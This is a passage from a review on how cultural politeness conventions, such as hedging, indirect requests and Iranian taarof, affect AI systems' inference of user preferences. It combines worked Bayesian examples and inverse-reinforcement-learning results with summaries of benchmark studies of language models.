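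In *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots*, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) tested how people take bad news from a robot. Participants chose a type of chocolate, then watched a video of a small robot telling them their choice was unavailable, either plainly or with phrases such as "I'm really sorry" and "unfortunately". Among 372 people, including native speakers of Danish, English and German, the apologetic robot came across as friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaged. The 40 Danish speakers also found the apologies formal, but speakers of the other languages did not.

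In the second experiment, 236 Danes, Germans and Poles did two short tasks and received praise and criticism from the robot. The researchers based the wording on feedback that people in each country had given and translated it into English. Participants did not always prefer their own country's style. Germans found Danish-style praise more motivating than Danes did, and German-style criticism got the worst ratings overall, especially from Danes.

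The method does not remove every difference. An apology at the end of a sentence is ordinary in English and unusual in German, and synthetic speech may sound better in one language than in another. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska also measured how people judge a robot, not how they ask it for things. But the design could be adapted to study requests. A robot could offer the same help in Korean and in English to people who had all been told to get a draft cut to 500 words. Differences in their requests would show how far conventions carry over to machines.

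### Learning what works

The way people address a machine changes as they use it. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 participants complete successive text-based tasks with a conversational AI system. Politeness fell over time, rose briefly when the second task began, and fell faster than in a set of conversations between people. It lasted longer when the system's icon was a human-like face. The brief rise suggests that people start with something like their ordinary manners and gradually drop them. Much of this decline may be harmless for preference inference, since leaving out a "thank you" removes no information about the task.

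People have a stronger reason to change how they ask when a machine misunderstands them. Williams and colleagues had half of their participants make requests to a robot that understood indirect requests, and half to one that took them literally. When asked "Can I have one water?", the literal robot replied "Yes, that is permissible" and waited for an order. One participant tried about a dozen polite variations before finding that "My order is water" worked, and then ordered cakes and noodles in the same form. The median share of indirect requests was 40% with the literal robot and 100% with the other. Each median comes from only about 25 people, split between two very different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

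Afterwards, seven participants, all of whom had dealt with the literal robot, said they would be more direct next time. One planned to "cut out unnecessary words used for politeness". They had learned the robot's convention but saw it as an unnatural way to talk.

People can also adapt without any obvious failure, when software proposes the words. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 60 Indian and 58 American participants four short writing tasks in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants wrote unaided. As the others typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with one key.

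| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Tasks in which they altered an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Average time per task, unaided | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

The two groups wrote more alike when they had suggestions. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. Both groups' texts shifted only slightly, but Indian texts moved further towards unaided American ones (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) than American texts did towards unaided Indian ones (0.12).

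Much of this concerns what people wrote about rather than how they make requests. The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, and Indian descriptions of Diwali written with suggestions tended to lose details of worship and ritual. The leave email is the most relevant here because it is a request to someone of higher rank. When people wrote it unaided, a simple program could tell Indian from American writers 82.9% of the time. When they wrote with suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, little better than the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". The test used only 118 emails, but the drop is large. It does not show which features of the emails disappeared, so the Indian writers may have lost a convention of deference or merely some habits of vocabulary.

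### Who bears the cost

When a system doesn't understand a person's convention, that person usually has to do extra work to be understood. Participants needed a median of six utterances to place three orders with the literal robot, compared with four with the robot that understood indirect requests. A participant who gave direct commands from the start needed no extra utterances. Elsweiler and colleagues warn that politeness could become a hidden "tax" if systems give less useful answers to users with certain communication styles.

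The writing experiment offers weaker evidence of such a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and concluded that Indians had to rely on the model more to get a similar benefit. But suggestions saved the two groups similar amounts of time overall. The two groups also differed by only about four percentage points in how often they altered suggestions, which could be due to chance with 144 Indian and 116 American tasks. The reported significance test used repeated samples of the same tasks, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Most of the Indian participants were probably not native English speakers, so their proficiency in English may explain some of the result.

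In ordinary chats, users do much of the work of fixing misunderstandings. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those, an underspecified request and a misreading by the model compounded each other. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, most often by correcting the misunderstanding directly and less often by rewording the request. These figures cover every kind of misunderstanding and do not separate out those caused by cultural differences.

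Some evidence also suggests that assistants adapt to users less than users adapt to them. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compared nearly 27,000 conversations, some between people and others between people and AI, and tracked accommodation, the way speakers adapt their language to each other. Accommodation settled at a stable level between people, but with AI it drifted down and did not recover. It declined more sharply on the assistant's side than on the user's, although both effects were small.

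Adjusting also has benefits. A user who usually hedges but learns to write "Cut it to 500 words" gets the right draft, and may find the habit useful with other software. The burden is small for someone who makes hundreds of requests, because they learn only once. It is larger for newcomers, occasional users, and anyone who finds the more direct wording rude.

### Logs that hide the mismatch

After users adapt, their conversation records can make it look as if the system had understood them all along. Suppose 100 direct users and 100 hedging users each ask for ten edits, and the assistant cuts too little whenever someone hedges. If every hedging user switches to direct wording after two bad edits, the assistant gets 200 of 2,000 requests wrong, or 10%, all in the hedging users' first two requests. A developer who examines only later requests will find 200 people who write directly and get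 what they ask for. Those requests look much the same if some hedging users stop using the product instead, because the later data no longer includes them.

Usage figures can even mislead developers. In the writing experiment, the Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans but gained less from each one. A developer who treated acceptance as approval would conclude that the model suited Indian users better.

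A developer could still learn from the early requests by comparing each user's first few messages with later ones and checking whether users who began by hedging had to reword more often. The developer would need to link each user's conversations over time. The comparison would also miss people who had already learned to be direct with another assistant, and those who accepted a 900-word draft that was still too long and shortened it by hand.

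If developers train the next model mainly on the later conversations, its training data will contain few hedged requests followed by the large cuts the users wanted. The model could then misinterpret a new user who hedges in the same way, even though the measured error rate on its training data had fallen to zero.

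## How an unmodelled convention leads to a wrong inference

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how badly a system can misread someone who hedges and whether further messages correct the error:

$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{signal}, \text{norm}) \;\propto\; P(\text{signal} \mid \text{preference}, \text{norm}) \times P(\text{preference})$$

The last factor is the prior, or how common the preference is before anyone says anything. The factor before it is the observation model, which now depends on the norm as well as the preference. The symbol ∝ means we multiply the two factors for each possible preference, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

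A system that leaves the norm out of this calculation in effect applies one norm to everybody, usually that of the people who supplied most of its data. The figures below describe an ideal reasoner with a given set of assumptions, not a current assistant. A trained model would come close to these figures only if its training data paired people's wording with what they wanted.

### The draft example in numbers

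Suppose that half of all users with a 1,000-word draft want a major cut, to 500 words, and half want a minor one, to 900. Each of them sends either a hedged message ("Perhaps it could be a little shorter") or a plain one ("Make this shorter"). The invented figures below give the share who hedge:

| | Want a major cut | Want a minor cut |
|---|---|---|
| Direct speakers | 10% | 80% |
| Indirect speakers | 70% | 90% |

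After one hedged message, a system tuned to direct speakers puts the probability of a major cut at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. If the user is an indirect speaker, the correct probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 44%.

At 44%, the minor cut is still more likely to be right, so a system that knew the norm would also make it if it had to guess. But it would have much more reason to ask. If a wrong draft wastes ten minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes two, guessing "minor" wastes 1.1 minutes on average when the chance of error is 11% and 4.4 minutes when it is 44%. The system tuned to direct speakers relies on the 11% figure, so it guesses when it should ask.

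Now suppose the same user sends three drafts, wants the same kind of cut each time and hedges each time. If the messages are independent given the preference, their probabilities multiply. The system tuned to direct speakers then calculates the probability that the user wants major cuts as 0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.8³), or 0.2%. The correct probability for an indirect speaker is 32%.

An indirect speaker who wants major cuts will not hedge every time, and one might hope that the plain messages would put the system right. To check, it helps to use log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a major cut divided by the probability of a minor one. They start at zero, and each message adds or subtracts a fixed amount. With the direct speakers' figures, a hedged message subtracts 2.08 and a plain one adds 1.50. This user hedges 70% of the time, so the average change per message is

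$$0.7 \times (-2.08) + 0.3 \times 1.50 \approx -1.0$$

After ten messages, the log odds will typically be around −10, which puts the chance that the user wants major cuts at about 1 in 22,000. More data has made the system surer of the wrong answer. If it used the indirect speakers' figures, the log odds would instead rise by about 0.15 per message, and it would need roughly 19 messages to become 95% sure of the right answer. A correct system learns more slowly than the misspecified one goes wrong because hedging is weak evidence when nearly everyone does it.

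The misspecified system goes wrong because it can classify users only as people who hedge 10% of the time or people who hedge 80% of the time. A user who hedges 70% of the time fits the second group far better. The system will eventually classify anyone who hedges more than about 42% of the time as wanting minor cuts.

Giving each message less weight only delays the error. If the system halved the effect of every message, the log odds would fall by 0.5 per message, and the system would reach the same wrong conclusion after twice as many messages.

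The calculation leaves out how users adapt after a bad edit. The system's confidence in a wrong inference is therefore most likely to keep growing where signals accumulate without correction, as in a fixed set of training data.

### Reading too much into a hedge

A system tuned to indirect speakers makes the opposite mistake. After one hedged message from a direct speaker, it puts the probability that the speaker wants a major cut at 44%, when the correct figure is 11%. After three hedged messages, it puts the probability at 32%, when the correct figure is 0.2%. It would keep asking what the speaker wanted after they had already been clear, or cut too deeply if it had reason to lean towards major cuts.

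With these figures, this error grows much more slowly. For a direct speaker who wants minor cuts, the log odds of a major cut rise by only about 0.02 per message, so the system stays undecided for a very long time. This slow growth depends on the invented numbers and is not a general rule. It happens here because a system that expects everyone to hedge learns little from a hedge, so a few hedges cannot make it very confident.

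In the same example, a developer could mistake a convention for a value. Suppose the developer finds that 44% of the people who hedge in some country want a major cut. Raising the system's prior for a major cut from 50% to 86% would reproduce that figure without changing its assumptions about wording, but this amounts to concluding that people there like heavy editing. When one of them sends a plain message, the adjusted system will estimate a 97% chance that they want a major cut, although the right figure is 75%. Comparing the system's estimates for both hedged and plain messages with what users wanted would reveal the mistake.

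### When no amount of data is enough

Now suppose the system knows all four figures in the table but, instead of assuming a norm, has to infer whether the user is direct or indirect. It could do this from how often the user hedges, because the four groups hedge at different rates. But it would need about a hundred messages to distinguish, with 95% confidence, an indirect speaker who wants major cuts (a 70% hedging rate) from a direct speaker who wants minor ones (80%). It would need fewer if each message were more informative. Some systems do estimate the user's norm as they go, as *Communicate to Play* (2024) does for players of a word game.

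If the 70% were 80% instead, an indirect speaker who wants major cuts and a direct speaker who wants minor cuts would both hedge 80% of the time. Every sequence of hedged and plain messages would be equally likely from either speaker, so a system that started by giving the two possibilities equal probability would still do so after a million messages. Statisticians would call the speaker's preference non-identifiable.

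Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about biased users. In their setting, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. One kind of biased user has a fixed chance of mistaking a success for a failure, or the reverse. If this user mistakes one success in five for a failure, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 40% of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs whose option really succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two made them.

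Biechy and colleagues also examine whether the observer can tell biased and unbiased users apart by intervening, for example by making a chosen option fail many times in a row. This works for confirmation bias, in which people explain away results that contradict what they already believe. An unbiased user abandons the failing option, while a biased one sticks with it. It doesn't work for a user who merely overlooks some successes, because that user recognises failures just as an unbiased user does.

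A politeness convention is probably more like the fixed bias than confirmation bias, so an unexpected reply might not reveal it. The assistant would do better to show both edits and ask which was closer, because the two users would then give different answers, unless politeness also affected their choice.

### What is known about inferring rewards with the wrong model

The draft example is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to work out a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from what the person does. To do this, they need an observation model for actions, called a behavioural model. Most use a simple one in which people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often. A learner can also misjudge why a person acts, for instance by treating someone who is teaching a task as if they were only doing it.

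In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that knows nothing in advance about how a person's wants turn into actions. They call the process that turns wants into actions a planner. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

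Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that people want to do exactly what they did. And for any sensible pair of planner and reward, there is a pair of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and always acts to get as little as possible of what they want.

In the draft example, a request for a shorter text might come from someone who wants a longer one and always asks for the opposite of what they want. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people that the messages don't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. People from different communities may share somewhat fewer of the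 assumptions about wording. Assigning users a goal before they write, as in the experiment described earlier, provides the missing information.

Real systems start with some assumptions, so it matters how much harm a partly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two difficulties. Under partial identifiability, as in the 80% case, several rewards fit the behaviour equally well even though the behavioural model is right. Under misspecification, as with the falling log odds, the behavioural model is wrong, and the system may infer a reward that the person does not have. Asking for more evidence of the right kind helps with partial identifiability, but a misspecified system may not detect that it needs to ask.

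Some errors about how people choose are harmless. Many systems assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose better actions, and a parameter called temperature sets how consistently they do so. The Bradley-Terry formula is the version for two options. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong temperature still ranks all courses of action correctly. If two populations differed only in how erratically they chose between drafts, a reward model fitted to either would still rank the drafts correctly.

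They also prove that a Boltzmann learner will identify the best course of action despite many other errors, provided that people still take the best action more often than any other. A learner that assumes people always act optimally does not tolerate errors in this way. If choosing how to word a message counts as an action, indirect speakers violate the Boltzmann learner's condition. A system tuned to direct speakers expects someone who wants a major cut to say so plainly, but an indirect speaker who wants one usually sends a hedged message.

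This is also why developers cannot treat a convention as noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly objects to using one fixed rationality setting for all human feedback, because the errors have a structure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines shifts in judgement that come from the rater's condition and go in a consistent direction. In its example, the share of raters who prefer one response moves from 50% to 53%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of about 0.12, and a larger dataset with the same shift will not reliably remove it. Where annotators differ from one another, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that has its own problems.

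Researchers disagree about how worried to be about small errors in a model of behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far apart two rewards are, instead of using the all-or-nothing comparison of their earlier work. They found that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, many models include a discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward that comes later. However small the error in the assumed rate, there is some true reward for which the learner could infer an almost unrelated one.

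Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny change in behaviour that ruins the inference, but it has to distort exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model:

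$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the true and inferred rewards, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the true and assumed behaviour, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two behaviours differ, and $c$ depends on how strongly the condition holds. A more accurate model of people then gives a stronger guarantee about the inferred reward.

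Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases in grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers brought the assumed behaviour closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred landing site shrank smoothly.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, measure the distance between rewards in a way that can be misleading, and leave it unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity fails in one simple navigation problem. Skalse and Abate also want a guarantee that covers every possible reward, though they note that ruling some rewards out could restore robustness. Hong and colleagues instead ask what happens on average in well-behaved cases, which is probably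 closer to what a developer needs to know.

Neither result is very reassuring about conventions. In the draft example, the system assumes that 10% of the people who want a major cut will hedge, when 70% do. The model's error is large, so even a bound that keeps the mistake in the inference proportional to it allows a large mistake. Encouragingly, the error is in principle correctable. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners in simulated tasks, including driving, and found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Similarly, a system that has the right figures can understand indirect speakers without much difficulty, though it may need more messages. However, these studies used simulated agents and games, and none tested a communicative norm.

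### A model of why people hedge

The draft example took the rates of hedging as given, whereas the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is an attempt to derive them from speakers' goals. It has three layers. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words by predicting how the literal listener will react, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker must have meant.

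*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) illustrates this with three faces. One has a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. A speaker who may use only one word says "glasses". A literal listener would consider the two faces with glasses equally likely. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits only that face, and so considers the face with glasses and a moustache more likely. In the simplest version of the model, that face has a probability of 60%.

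To explain politeness, researchers add social goals. In symbols, with $w$ for the words and $s$ for what the speaker wants to convey:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_0(s \mid w) &\propto [\![w]\!](s)\, P(s) \\
S_1(w \mid s) &\propto \exp\big[\varphi_i \ln L_0(s \mid w) + \varphi_s U_s(w) - C(w)\big] \\
L_1(s \mid w) &\propto S_1(w \mid s)\, P(s)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line describes the literal listener, where $[\![w]\!](s)$ is high if the words literally fit $s$. The second describes the speaker, who weighs informing the listener ($\varphi_i$) against being kind ($\varphi_s$) and the effort of extra words ($C$). The third describes the pragmatic listener, which applies Bayes' rule again, with the speaker as the observation model and the weights as part of the norm.

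A second invented calculation shows how much one weight can matter. Suppose a literal listener assigns a major cut a probability of 10% after the hedged message and 90% after the plain one. A speaker who cares only about informing the listener will hedge 10% of the time when they want a major cut and 90% when they want a minor one. Adding a courtesy bonus of three points for hedging raises those rates to 69% and 99%. After a hedged message, a pragmatic listener who knows about the bonus assigns a major cut a probability of 41%, while one who does not assigns it 10%. This nearly reproduces the gap between 44% and 11%, even though the two communities use the same words with the same literal meanings.

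Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, tested a more elaborate version of the model on 202 people in the United States. In one scenario, Bob asked Ann about his poem, which she had privately rated from zero to three hearts. Participants chose what Ann would say, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing", if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both, participants favoured phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The best model included a third goal, to appear both kind and honest, and explained the data at least 50,000 times better than any version without all three goals.

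A listener who hears "It was amazing" therefore has to judge how good the poem was and also how much Ann cares about being kind. Yoon and colleagues expected both the weights and what listeners value to vary between cultures, but all their participants came from one country.

People seem to revise their assumptions about a speaker. A listener who hears "the tall glass" normally expects a shorter glass to be nearby. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a 2021 experiment found no detectable sign of this expectation when the speaker had been adding needless adjectives, leaving out useful ones and misnaming objects.

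One objection to the framework is that people also follow habit. In *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness*, participants learned an artificial language in which the more successful polite form was not always the more common one. They favoured the more successful form but still drifted towards forms they had recently seen others use. Language models given the same task relied almost entirely on their instructions. The participants' drift fits Davis's view of conventions and suggests that social goals alone will not predict how often people hedge.

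Language models also differ from people on the poem task. In *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found that the larger models' answers correlated well with those of Yoon and colleagues' participants, at up to 0.84 for GPT-4o. But the models usually gave the same answer every time, while people's answers varied, and the models tended to stay polite even when the goal was only to inform. A system that expected users to word things as it does would be too confident about what any one phrase means.

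### British and American readings of "quite" and "very"

*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) used RSA models to investigate whether a cultural difference between British and American English speakers comes from the meanings of words or from the weights that speakers put on politeness. In the first of three experiments, 23 British and 26 American participants read short exchanges, such as Amy thanking Lisa for baking tips with "You've been very helpful", and rated how helpful Amy had found the tips. The researchers combined seven descriptions, including "boring" and "impressive", with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely", and compared each combination with the same sentence without the modifier.

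British and American participants ranked the five modifiers in the same order of strength. The British took "quite" to be weaker than the Americans did and "very" to be stronger, each by 0.28 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ reliably on the other three words. The difference for "quite" was reliable only in negative descriptions. A system tuned to American usage would therefore be more likely to overestimate how strongly a British user means the complaint that a draft is "quite boring" than to misjudge faint praise.

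The second experiment, with 39 people, moved the same phrases from the dialogue into the narrator's description, where nobody has a reason to be polite. British and American participants no longer differed over "very", but they still differed over "quite", which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in Britain and America. In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each sentence was. These ratings helped to predict how people interpreted the modifiers overall, but differences between British and American ratings did not explain why the two groups interpreted the modifiers differently.

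Machino and colleagues then fitted nine versions of an RSA model to the dialogue data. Each allowed different things to vary between the countries. AIC and BIC are scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters, BIC more heavily, and lower is better:

| What may differ between countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on politeness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
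| Weight on informativity | 16 | 22,520 | 22,618 |
| Cost of adding a modifier | 16 | 22,529 | 22,627 |
| Cost and informativity | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | **22,590** |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| Literal meanings of all modifiers | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | **22,448** | 22,631 |

The version in which everything differs between the two countries has the best AIC, and Machino and colleagues conclude that word meaning, informativity and cost all contribute. Giving both countries the same cost or the same weight on informativity made the fit clearly worse. Removing politeness from the model made almost no difference.

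The evidence is strongest for a difference in word meanings, because both scores support it. Whether informativity and cost also differ depends on which score one trusts. By BIC, the model in which only the meaning of "quite" differs does best, and the model in which everything differs does slightly worse than the one in which nothing does. The first experiment had about 20 to 25 people per country, which may be too few to settle the question.

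The weak result for politeness does not prove that politeness is unimportant. Machino and colleagues suggest that their ratings may be a poor measure of what speakers gain by being kind, or that one weight per country averages over communities with different habits. The sentences they tested were also opinions and thanks, and people may well hedge a request for reasons that do not apply to a remark about baking tips.

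If the main difference is in what "quite" means, it is more a matter of vocabulary than of communicative norms as defined here, and a developer could correct it one word at a time. A difference in how much speakers avoid the effort of saying more, or in how informative they try to be, would affect how people interpret every added modifier. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment for "a little shorter", in which people from two countries would ask for a cut of known size and others from both countries would guess its size.

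## Indirect requests and ritual refusals given to language models

When a user writes "The introduction feels long", the assistant has to work out whether this is a request, what the user wants done and how firmly. It may take the remark literally and agree without changing anything, even though the user wanted a cut, or it may shorten the introduction when the user only wanted an opinion. A refusal such as "No, don't trouble yourself" is also ambiguous, since it may be final or a polite step before accepting.

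Researchers test these judgements by asking a model what a speaker meant, usually in a multiple-choice question, or by having it play a role and scoring its reply. A failure can mean that the model wrongly inferred what someone wants, that it lacks knowledge of a custom or doesn't apply it, or that it reads the language poorly. Some tests distinguish between these explanations much better than others.

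### Requests that look like remarks

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, put each of 120 Korean sentences into two situations. In one, a woman getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and he answers, "It's nice outside." In the other, the couple have a free weekend, he has been lying on the sofa, and she says the same words to suggest going out. A model that gets the first right and the second wrong can evidently read the sentence, so poor Korean is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tested twelve models, nearly all from early 2024, and 52 Korean adults in their twenties or aged 30. Some of the scores were:

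| | Literal use | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adults | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Solar 10.7B | 84.4% | 45.6% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the literal uses but 22 points lower on the indirect ones, which is consistent with a bias towards literal meaning. Apart from Claude 3 Opus, the models scored an average of 31.6 points lower on indirect uses. Most of their errors came from confusing the literal and indirect meanings rather than picking an unrelated option.

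Statements meant as requests or suggestions were the hardest kind to interpret. People identified 72.5% of them, Claude 3 Opus 63.3% and GPT-4 38.3%. Errors in the answer key may partly explain these scores. In one item, a restaurant employee tells a queue of customers "It's sold out", which the key classes as a suggestion to eat elsewhere. The key is probably wrong here, since all 52 people and all twelve models took the statement as information. By contrast, 51 people and ten models recognised a request when someone pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold."

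These results are good evidence that the models of 2024 often misjudged what a speaker wanted. Koo and colleagues ran no matching test in another language, so the results are not evidence of a cultural mismatch.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight newer models on 57 Korean and 45 English items, each with a picture of a scene, a remark and four possible purposes for the remark. It graded the remarks on three levels adapted from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project: conventionally indirect requests, strong hints ("I wish we had some fresh air") and mild hints ("The air feels stuffy").

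| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 78% |
| HyperCLOVA (Korean-specific) | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 52% |
| LLaVA 7B | 51% | 25% |

Across all eight models, accuracy on the three levels was 80%, 85% and 45% in English, and 77%, 58% and 50% in Korean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 together did better, but still missed 30% of the mild hints in English and 25% in Korean.

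Kim and colleagues describe several kinds of error without counting them. Models often treated the remark as a comment on the scene and overlooked a cluttered room or a troubled face. They sometimes took the words too literally, or read a hidden purpose into a simple remark. In Korean, models frequently read too little into what people said, and some errors came from gaps in knowledge of Korean food, generational differences or words that imitate sounds and movements.

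The gap between languages is hard to interpret because the Korean and English items were different and the study reports no human scores. Gemini 3 made about three errors in English and seven in Korean, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small open models' scores dropped much more in Korean, and their weak Korean probably explains a good part of that. The pictures also mattered less than the researchers intended. When they shuffled the pictures so that they no longer matched the remarks, GPT-5.2 still scored 73% in English and 65% in Korean, and Gemini 3 scored about 80% in both, so the models could often choose the right answer from the words and the answer options alone.

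The most recent results, from November 2026, come from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), which tested eight models on several kinds of implied meaning in English and Mandarin Chinese. It adapted most of the English items to Chinese culture so that the two sets matched. On indirect speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 100% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 93% and 98%. The small Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88% in English to 37% in Chinese on matched scenarios, apparently because its Chinese is weak. The test had only 20 matched indirect-speech scenarios per language, each tried with three prompts, but the results suggest that good current models seldom miss an indirect request when a short story sets the scene clearly.

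More than 84% of the eight models' errors on indirect speech were literal readings. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because those options share words with the remark. If so, multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models read remarks literally, since an assistant in ordinary use isn't given a literal paraphrase to choose.

Models can also avoid the literal reading and still misinterpret the speaker. When the researchers prompted models to consider the speaker's beliefs and intentions before answering, literal readings made up a smaller share of the errors, but other wrong interpretations took their place. Across all the tasks, this prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's English score from 81% to 85% and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 93% to 92%. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so products that reason at length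 before answering may behave differently.

The same models interpreted indirect answers less accurately than indirect requests. The test used 718 short exchanges per language in which someone answered a yes-or-no question indirectly, as Barb does when she says that she has to work. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which recognised almost every hinted request, correctly judged whether the answer meant yes or no 86% of the time in English and 89% in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash was correct 66% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

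### Taarof

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in Iran in which people show respect by making offers, declining them and insisting. What they say often differs from what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would recognise the courtesy and insist on paying, while a passenger who took the offer literally would thank the driver and leave.

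The same ritual makes refusals hard to interpret. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a version in which a guest declines food twice and accepts the third offer. But a guest who is full also declines, and may have to do so firmly several times before the host believes it.

Bayes' rule shows why the first refusal is poor evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all guests want the food. Those who want it decline each of the first two offers 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, while those who don't want it decline every offer 95% of the time. After one refusal, the probability that the guest wants the food is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or 49%, barely below the initial 50%. After three refusals it is 9%. A system built on the assumption that people who want food decline it only 5% of the time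 would put the probability at 5% after the first refusal and stop offering.

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built TaarofBench, a test of this custom. Its 450 role-play scenarios cover 12 topics, including gifts, payments, compliments and requests. Each scenario gives a setting, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model replies in the second role. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. For example, a CEO should accept when an employee offers a traditional tea, because declining could seem disrespectful.

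The researchers took the expected behaviour from 15 academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios. Some were heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language but are not native speakers.

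| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers (11) | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (11) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians (11) | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people from outside the culture. They were 40 to 48 percentage points behind native speakers where the custom applied, and roughly level with people where it didn't. They were generally polite but often failed to follow the custom. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies followed the custom where it applied. The models typically failed by accepting an offer straight away, thanking someone for a compliment or asking directly for help.

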